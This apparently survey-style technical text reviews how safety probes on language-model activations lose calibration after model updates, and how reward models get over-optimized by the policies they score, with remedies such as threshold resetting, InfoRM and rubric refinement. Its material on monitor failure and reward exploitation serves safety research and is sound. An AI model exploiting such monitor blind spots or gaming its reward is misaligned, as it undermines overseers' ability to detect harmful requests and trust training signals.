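Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

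Distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, comparable to the simulated noise at σ = 0.02. The probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053 across both kinds of model. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, so movement perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect it, and the size of the rotation is a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

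Tsatsos also trained new probes on the successors. In all eight cases, the new probe separated the prompts slightly better than the original probe had on the base model. This is evidence against the claim that instruction tuning blurs the classes, and here the models compared were the same size. The task was different, though, since these probes detected harmful requests rather than toxic comments.

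A safety filter can fail even when its AUC is stable, because the filter also depends on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed through 16 updates of public models. In 18 comparisons, no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. But when they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

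Some model updates weaken detection. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

Both failures can occur when the scores of harmful and harmless prompts move together. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the filter flag 9% of harmless prompts. In the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the spread of the scores often changed too. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the 63 cases for which Shire and Kim had registered a prediction.

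False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from a base model. The other nine comparisons were mostly between chat models or successive stages of their training. False alarms doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Other updates do reduce the AUC. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits, and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

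| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much the probes degraded depended heavily on what they were meant to detect. Across all updates, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes use.

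Shire and Kim found a much smaller median loss after LoRA, about 0.009, and could not explain the difference from Duan's result. One possible reason is that they chose the layer where each probe worked best before the update, whereas Duan pooled results from six fixed layers. In Shire and Kim's tests of released models, the AUC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

Fine-tuning can make a threshold miss its target false-alarm rate even when it hardly changes the AUC. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety data. They ran each kind of training only once.

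### Repairing the classifier

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers with every model update. The later results support retraining as a remedy, though they don't always show that it is necessary. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the embeddings still held most of the information that separates the classes. That information can survive even when a model is trained against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models fine-tuned against detectors of harmful content. New probes trained on those models separated harmful from harmless examples almost as well as probes on the original models did.

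Realignment needs no new labels. Developers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the transformed activations. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted recovering half the lost AUC as success. Probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUC of 0.855.

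Realignment does not reliably correct the threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted the transformation by ridge regression, a standard linear method, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold directly worked better. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons that started from a base model, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target.

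A probe can have the correct false-alarm rate and still catch fewer harmful prompts than it used to. After the Mistral update that had raised false alarms to 15%, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. Developers therefore also need labelled harmful prompts, and need to measure both detection and false alarms at the threshold in use. All 18 of Shire and Kim's main comparisons, including the two Mistral failures, passed a check based on Duan's AUC criteria.

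None of these repairs can restore a distinction that the embeddings have lost. Preventing collapse means constraining the embeddings during training, which researchers call regularizing the representation. Moalla and colleagues penalized changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons, which reduced the collapse in their agents' performance. Scannell and colleagues rounded each component of the embedding to one of a few values, which preserved the embedding's rank. Neither group tested its method on a reward model or a safety classifier. Sahoo and colleagues suggested regularization to protect against drift too, but did not try it.

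## Reward models scoring a policy that has moved away from their training data

A reward model can fail even if its weights never change, because the policy it scores changes at every training step. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses that an earlier policy wrote. As training continues, the policy writes responses unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

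### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

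They optimized the policies in two ways: with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is to write a response than the original policy was. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

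Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial gain and β sets the later loss, and both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

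Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score and the noise have the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors quality and noise equally, so a 2-point gain in proxy score brings an expected 1-point gain in gold score. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The measured decline therefore means either that the noise has a different form or that the proxy makes systematic errors on the responses that optimization favors.

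More training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons did. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

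Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how far a given amount of data can take a policy. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N independent draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The benefit of extra data therefore grows very slowly. Raising pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), since moving the policy further risks over-optimization.

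The model assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models do generalize. Still, Aouad and colleagues' formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gain in their experiments. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled.

### Why the ranking fails on new responses

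A reward model can be accurate on almost everything the old policy writes and still misrank much of what the new policy writes. If training maximizes a reward r(x) minus a KL penalty of strength c, the ideal new policy writes each response x with a probability proportional to

π_old(x) · exp(r(x)/c)

where π_old(x) is the old policy's probability of writing it. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that the exponential amplifies errors where the reward is high. A small average error on the old policy's responses therefore does not guarantee a good new policy, and errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage.

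Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but the reward model mistakenly scores it 5, while it scores every other response 0. Only about one in 5,000 pairs from the old policy includes a bad response, so the error would barely lower measured ranking accuracy. If c is 0.5, training makes the bad responses exp(10), or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the others, and they make up 69% of the new policy's output. About 43% of pairs then contain one bad response and one other response, and the reward model ranks all of these pairs wrongly.

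Collecting more comparisons from the old policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data, its best fit to the old policy's responses generally differs from its best fit to the new policy's. The paper demonstrates this with a policy that chooses points on a plane and a reward model with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model's ranking accuracy on the policy's own choices fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined.

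### Responses from unfamiliar models

Hong and colleagues separated the effect of new prompts from the effect of new kinds of response. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold standard, and trained their own reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models. They then generated further responses with four models that had not contributed to UltraFeedback, and built four test sets:

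| Test set | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Seen in training | Seen in training |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Seen in training |
| Response-disjoint | Seen in training | New |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New |

Kendall's τ measures how well a reward model's ranking agrees with ArmoRM's. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On new prompts with responses from familiar models, one ordinary reward model had a τ of 0.705. When the responses also came from new models, τ fell to 0.587. If there were no ties, the share of pairs it put in the same order as ArmoRM fell from about 85% to 79%. Most of the other reward models tested also lost more than 10% of their τ.

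Some of this loss may come from harder comparisons. The four new models all have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so their responses may be closer in quality than those in UltraFeedback. The loss is also closer to overfitting than to "over-optimization", as Hong and colleagues call it, because their test doesn't train a policy.

### Hidden states that spread too far

Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to the way Bradley–Terry training changes the reward model's hidden states. The reward is the product of the final layer's weight vector W and the final hidden state h, so it depends on the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and the angle ψ between them:

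r = W · h = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

The reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, Δr, is W · (h_chosen − h_rejected). Training can widen it by lengthening W, moving the two hidden states further apart, or aligning their difference more closely with W.

W hardly changes in length. It starts with a norm of about 1, and the size of its gradient is

σ(−Δr) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

where σ is again the sigmoid function. At first, the two hidden states are close together, which makes the second factor small. Later, the reward gap is large, which makes the first factor small. In the trained models, the norm of W was still about 1.

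Most of the widening must therefore come from the hidden states. Each update pushes h_chosen in the direction of W and h_rejected in the opposite direction. The push weakens as the gap grows but never stops. Over one epoch of training, the average distance between the two hidden states grew, and a minority of pairs ended up especially far apart.

Lengthening a hidden state without changing its direction makes the reward more extreme. Suppose response A's hidden state has a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.06 with W, while response B's has a norm of 140 and a cosine of 0.05. A's hidden state is better aligned with W, but A gets a reward of 6 and B gets 7. An unfamiliar writing style that happens to produce long hidden states can change the ranking in this way.

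This over-dispersion is the opposite of embedding collapse. The hidden states spread out and the scores become more extreme, but the reward model ranks unseen responses less accurately.

### The sum-to-zero penalty

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

λ · (average of all rewards in the batch)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reward models trained with the penalty had norms that varied less, and they agreed best with ArmoRM on all four test sets. The researchers also trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a penalized one. ArmoRM's scores for the first policy's responses levelled off in the second half of training, while its scores for the second policy's responses kept rising.

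In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the penalty and compared it with a public one trained on the same data without it. Policies trained against the two models had these results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares responses with those of a reference model:

| Policy | Average response length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
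| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The penalized reward model led to responses about 40% shorter and a win rate 7% higher in relative terms, or 0.61 percentage points. That is equivalent to about five more wins on the benchmark's 805 prompts. The public model's developers had trained it themselves, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

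On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the penalty shifted errors from hard pairs to easy ones. At the strongest setting, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The change could still be worthwhile, since the RM-Bench paper found that hard-pair accuracy best predicts how well a trained policy performs.

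### Whether the spread causes the failure

Hong and colleagues call the dispersion of norms the main source of over-optimization. Two of their other experiments fit this explanation. A loss that pushes rewards further apart worsened ranking, and one that stops widening the gap beyond a fixed margin sometimes improved it.

But the penalty as defined in the paper does not directly limit how spread out the rewards are. It applies to the batch average, so a pair with rewards of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. Its gradient pushes every reward in the batch by the same amount. The gradient given in the paper is instead proportional to each response's own reward, which would be correct for a penalty on the average of the squared rewards. Over many random batches, the penalty does discourage pairs in which both rewards are very high or both are very low, but it does not limit the gap between chosen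 and rejected responses.

The differences in norm also look small. Hong and colleagues plot norms from about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model and from 90.75 to 92.75 for a Llama model. If individual responses vary no more than this, differences in norm alone would change a reward by at most about 7% for the Qwen model and 2% for the Llama model, so most of the differences between rewards must come from the angle.

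A third loss, which divides the reward gap by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), removes the incentive to produce extreme rewards. Models trained with it did worse than ordinarily trained ones on every test set. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and that training should restrain it only gently. However, the divided gap can never exceed √2, so a model trained this way can never give the preferred response more than about an 80% chance of winning. That limit could explain the poor results regardless of the role the norms play.

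The penalty also changed the directions of the hidden states. The ordinary model's hidden states had an effective rank of 23.3 on its training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the penalized model's had ranks of 33.5 and 33.6. The ordinary model represented its training examples in fewer dimensions while spreading them further apart. The experiments show that the penalty often helps, but not that it does so by reducing the dispersion of norms. A more direct test would be to give all of a trained model's hidden states the same norm and check whether it ranks unseen responses better.

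### Retraining with importance weights

A penalty applied before policy training cannot anticipate where the policy will go. The obvious alternative is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, but that is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. A pair of responses a and b gets the weight

w = [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] × [π_new(b) / π_old(b)]

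If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, the pair counts four times as much. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights, train the policy against it, and repeat. This requires no new responses or labels, but it requires the old policy's probability for each response, which developers often lack for public preference datasets.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A gold reward model scored the policy's summaries higher than reference summaries in 73.6% of cases, compared with 62.9% after ordinary PPO training. On a chatbot task the gains were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia and from 66.1% to 69.5% for a Qwen model.

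The weights seem to account for only part of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous round instead of the original policy. In single runs on the summarization task, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%.

The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns one million into 1.014. Their proof that the method finds the best reward model for the new policy assumes exact weights, so it does not apply to these altered ones. Powers of up to 0.03 gave similar or slightly worse results.

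Reweighting also cannot add information that the comparisons lack, so it is weakest where the policy has moved furthest. If the old policy almost never used a trick that the new policy has learned, few or no labelled pairs contain it.

### Adding the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that continuously updates the reward model during training. R2M records the policy's last-layer hidden states as the policy generates a response. A small attention layer extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's hidden state. The policy's share of this combination grows during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, which adds little computation.

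With RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, R2M raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summarization, it raised a Pythia model's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama model's win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO.

R2M needs no new human labels because the reward model labels its own training data. For each prompt, it treats the response it scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. If the reward model overrates a response, this step reinforces the mistake. The model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs still rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one experiment and 78.6% in another. But UltraFeedback's responses come from other language models, so these gains do not show that R2M ranked the changed policy's own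 responses better.

R2M also needs access to the policy's hidden states, and its attention layer must be trained for each new policy. Without that training, adding the hidden states made results worse. R2M may also give training another way to raise the score without improving the response, because the policy's hidden states affect its reward.

### An information bottleneck and its outliers

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit what the reward model can learn about a response in the first place. An encoder converts each response into a bell-curve distribution over vectors. The model draws a vector from it, and a small network turns that vector into a reward. Training minimizes

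−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

Each KL term measures how far a response's distribution is from a fixed standard distribution. Recording any detail of a response increases this penalty, so the encoder should keep only the details that help predict preferences.

In simulations with a gold reward model, Miao and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels. The policy's gold score eventually fell when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with InfoRM. In a test with real human preference data, GPT-4 compared the policies' responses to helpfulness prompts. It preferred the InfoRM-trained policy's responses in 54.5% of comparisons and those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 12%. When the ordinary reward model was combined with a KL penalty, the figures were 49% and 19.5%.

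The bottleneck cannot remove a misleading feature that predicts the labels. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training favors an encoder that keeps it.

InfoRM can also help detect over-optimization. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses with typical symptoms, such as excessive caution, repetition or straying from the request. Most of the flagged responses were outliers in the bottleneck's vector space, far from what the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. To track such outliers, the researchers group the policy's current responses into clusters and calculate a Cluster Separation Index:

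CSI = Σ (number of responses in cluster i) × (distance from the cluster's center to the nearest old response)

If 100 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 125. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. Developers can use such a jump as a signal to stop training.

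Developers have to compute the index on test prompts during training, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it reacts with some delay. It works only in InfoRM's vector space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states are only weakly related to over-optimization. InfoRM can monitor a policy trained on a different reward model, but developers have to train InfoRM first. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A response could also be an outlier because it is much better than anything the old policy wrote, and the index would miss a flawed response that resembles ordinary ones.

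A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures outliers by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the old responses vary in each direction. Over-optimized responses had much larger distances than normal ones. The new version also uses this finding to discourage outliers during policy training.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

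Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs. Those responses come from other models, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on them can be misleading when the policy's own responses are different. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much rewards vary between responses, which affects how quickly a policy learns. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

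Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that do better. They studied 14 public reward models on mathematics, where the correctness of an answer is a clear gold standard. For each reward model, they used best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 solutions and plotted curves of reward and true accuracy. Their measure of over-optimization, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. It correlated strongly with the results of both best-of-n sampling and PPO training, but calculating it for one reward model took over 500,000 model runs.

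They then tested 16 cheaper benchmark designs to see which best predicted γ. The table shows six of them, with r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark's scores account for:

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by the same early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
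| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses the first design for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the GPT-4o rewrites, because people often skip steps. A reward model can therefore tell many correct solutions from wrong ones by their length or style, which is of little use when a policy writes all of its solutions in a similar style. The better designs make correct and wrong solutions look alike and draw them from many models. Comparing several responses per prompt also helps, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, for a fixed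 budget, adding responses per prompt improved a benchmark more than adding prompts.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked their benchmark against human preferences. They trained policies with different reward models, had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the resulting policies, and looked for the benchmark measures that best predicted those preferences. This avoids relying on another model as the gold standard, but it is too expensive to repeat for every new reward model.

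A benchmark that predicts γ very well may not be the best predictor of results from a particular training method. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one benchmark design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. Results also varied by subject. In a smaller test with nine reward models, scores on the safety part of RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with how well best-of-n sampling handled harmful and harmless requests. Kim and colleagues' own design had a positive rank correlation of more than 0.6 on the same task, though they caution that these results were less stable because an LLM judge graded the responses.

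## Reward models and rubrics that cannot rank the best responses

As Higuchi and colleagues pointed out, errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization comes mainly from failing to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The paper supports this with a theorem and proposes a way to write rubrics that better distinguish between strong responses.

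### How much each score level counts

The theorem concerns the ideal policy described in the previous section, which multiplies the old policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β). Here r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the gold rewards of the old policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a response with a gold reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of them. Suppose also that the proxy reward is some function f of the gold reward and has the same even spread. The new policy's expected gold reward is then

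∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

In this formula, u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of the responses that receive it. Each score level has a weight proportional to e^(u/β), and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Because gold rewards are evenly spread, the result is also the new policy's win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats one from the old policy.

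With β = 0.2, the weights are proportional to e^(5u). The top tenth of scores gets (e⁵ − e^4.5)/(e⁵ − 1) of the weight, or about 40%, and the bottom tenth gets (e^0.5 − 1)/(e⁵ − 1), or about 0.4%. A weaker penalty increases the contrast, and at β = 0.05 the top tenth gets 86%.

Zhang and colleagues plotted win rates for proxies that rank the best or the worst responses in reverse order. The table applies their formula to two such proxies, and to one that swaps the best tenth of responses with the worst tenth:

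| Proxy's error | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Bottom nine tenths in reverse order | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Best and worst tenths swapped | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that at β = 0.02, a proxy that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly does better than one that ranks only the other nine tenths correctly. At β = 0.2, the reverse is true. Reversing the order of the top tenth then does almost no harm, because the misranked responses are all better than 90% of what the policy wrote before training. Even without a KL penalty, this error lowers the win rate only from a peak of about 0.925 to 0.9.

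The swap does far more damage. The weight e^(u/β) depends on a response's proxy score, not its quality, so the worst error is to give a bad response a top score. The theorem therefore supports the claim that errors among the highest scores matter most, but it does not show that these errors are mainly confusions between great and excellent responses.

### What the theorem leaves out

For win rates, it is a mild assumption that gold rewards are evenly spread, because any gold reward without ties can be replaced by its percentile. The assumptions about the proxy are more restrictive. If the proxy is a function of the gold reward, two equally good responses always get the same score, which rules out a proxy that scores the longer one higher.

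The proxy must also have the same score distribution as the gold reward, which rules out ties. This keeps the comparison fair, since every proxy then moves the policy by the same KL divergence. But rubrics with few criteria often produce ties, and Zhang and colleagues worry about ties among strong responses. If a rubric gave the whole top tenth the same score and ranked everything else correctly, the win rate would level off at 0.95 and never fall. Ties at the top can therefore stop a policy from improving, but the win rate falls only if the rubric scores some responses in the wrong order.

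### Refining a rubric with pairs of strong responses

A policy that still needs training seldom writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. They found that an ordinary reward model learned little that was useful from these responses. On health prompts, a policy trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model had a win rate of 26.8% when the reward model's training pairs came from the policy's starting model, and 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, at 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that an LLM judge scores highly.

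A rubric restricts the reward to stated criteria, which should make it less sensitive to a stronger model's style. In this study each criterion has a yes-or-no answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. Each round of refinement then has three steps:

1. Score all the candidate responses with the current rubric.
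2. Take the two with the highest scores.
3. Show both to GPT-4.1 and ask it to improve the rubric so that it separates strong responses. GPT-4.1 can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the inner corner of the eye. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added several criteria to the rubric, including one that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only the first response mentioned imaging, and it scored 25 out of 27 on the new rubric, while the second scored 22.

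In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar step on a much larger scale. They take two top-scoring responses to each prompt and ask a model what would make an excellent response exceptional. Their dataset has about 110,000 rubrics. Even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models they trained, averages only about 0.6 out of 1 on them.

### Results in health and finance

Zhang and colleagues used their rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini checking whether responses met the criteria. They compared rubrics refined with "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rubrics refined with "great" responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse version of the rubrics, they drew candidate responses from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the developer's finished version of the same model.

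The researchers also measured how often each rubric ranked two responses in the same order as GPT-4.1 did. High-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
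| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Before training, the policy won 10.8% of comparisons in health and 5.8% in finance.

The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, which differ only in response quality. The great pair led to better policies in both fields and raised accuracy more on high-reward pairs, while the good pair did slightly better on low-reward ones. The value of diversity is less clear, because choosing the best two responses from 16 models may also raise their quality. Accuracy on high-reward pairs was 1.3 points lower with the diverse pairs, but with 1,000 prompts that difference could easily be chance.

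In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. When the rubrics were refined with four diverse pairs, the decline began much later, so refinement delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it.

### Ties counted as errors

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as incorrect, so an accuracy of 40.3% on pairs is not necessarily worse than guessing. Under that rule, a rubric that ties 40% of pairs and orders the rest at random would score 30% on average. If each tie counted half, as in the AUC, the same rubric would score 50%.

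This way of counting also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Accuracy on high-reward pairs rose by 8.9 points with four great pairs, but a rubric could achieve the same rise by breaking ties at random in 18% of pairs, without recognizing quality any better. The higher win rates suggest that the rubrics did more than break ties at random, but the accuracy figures cannot show how much more.

Even after refinement, the rubrics ranked fewer than half of the high-reward pairs correctly, compared with almost 70% of the low-reward pairs. Part of this gap may exist because the high-reward pairs are harder to rank. Two responses from a finished model are probably closer in quality than two from a base model, which sometimes writes a very poor response.

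In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the refinement method counting each tie as half correct and using a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to write the rubrics. Average accuracy over nine sets of response pairs was 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 74.0% for refined ones, so some of the improvement does not depend on how ties are counted. Refinement raised accuracy from 53.7% to 68.1% on reasoning problems but lowered it from 74.7% to 72.4% on a set of difficult chat responses.

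Another test suggests that rubrics written by language models are still weakest at ranking the best responses. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited responses so that they passed or failed one rubric, then checked how their scores changed on another. The generated rubrics matched expert-written ones more closely on edits that made responses worse than on edits that made them better. When the researchers edited responses to pass every generated criterion, scores on the expert rubrics rose significantly only with the rubrics written by Opus 5, one of the three models tested.

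### The same model as author and judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the trained policies, so that disagreements between the rubric writer and a separate judge would not obscure the effect of the candidate responses. But a rubric can encode GPT-4.1's preferences, and a policy that learns them will win more comparisons without becoming more useful to people.

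The results on benchmarks with expert-written criteria reduce this concern. Refining the initial rubrics with four diverse pairs raised the policy's score from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on PRBench-Finance, a similar benchmark for finance. Both gains look more modest than the corresponding gains in win rate, which were 12.7 and 12.4 percentage points.

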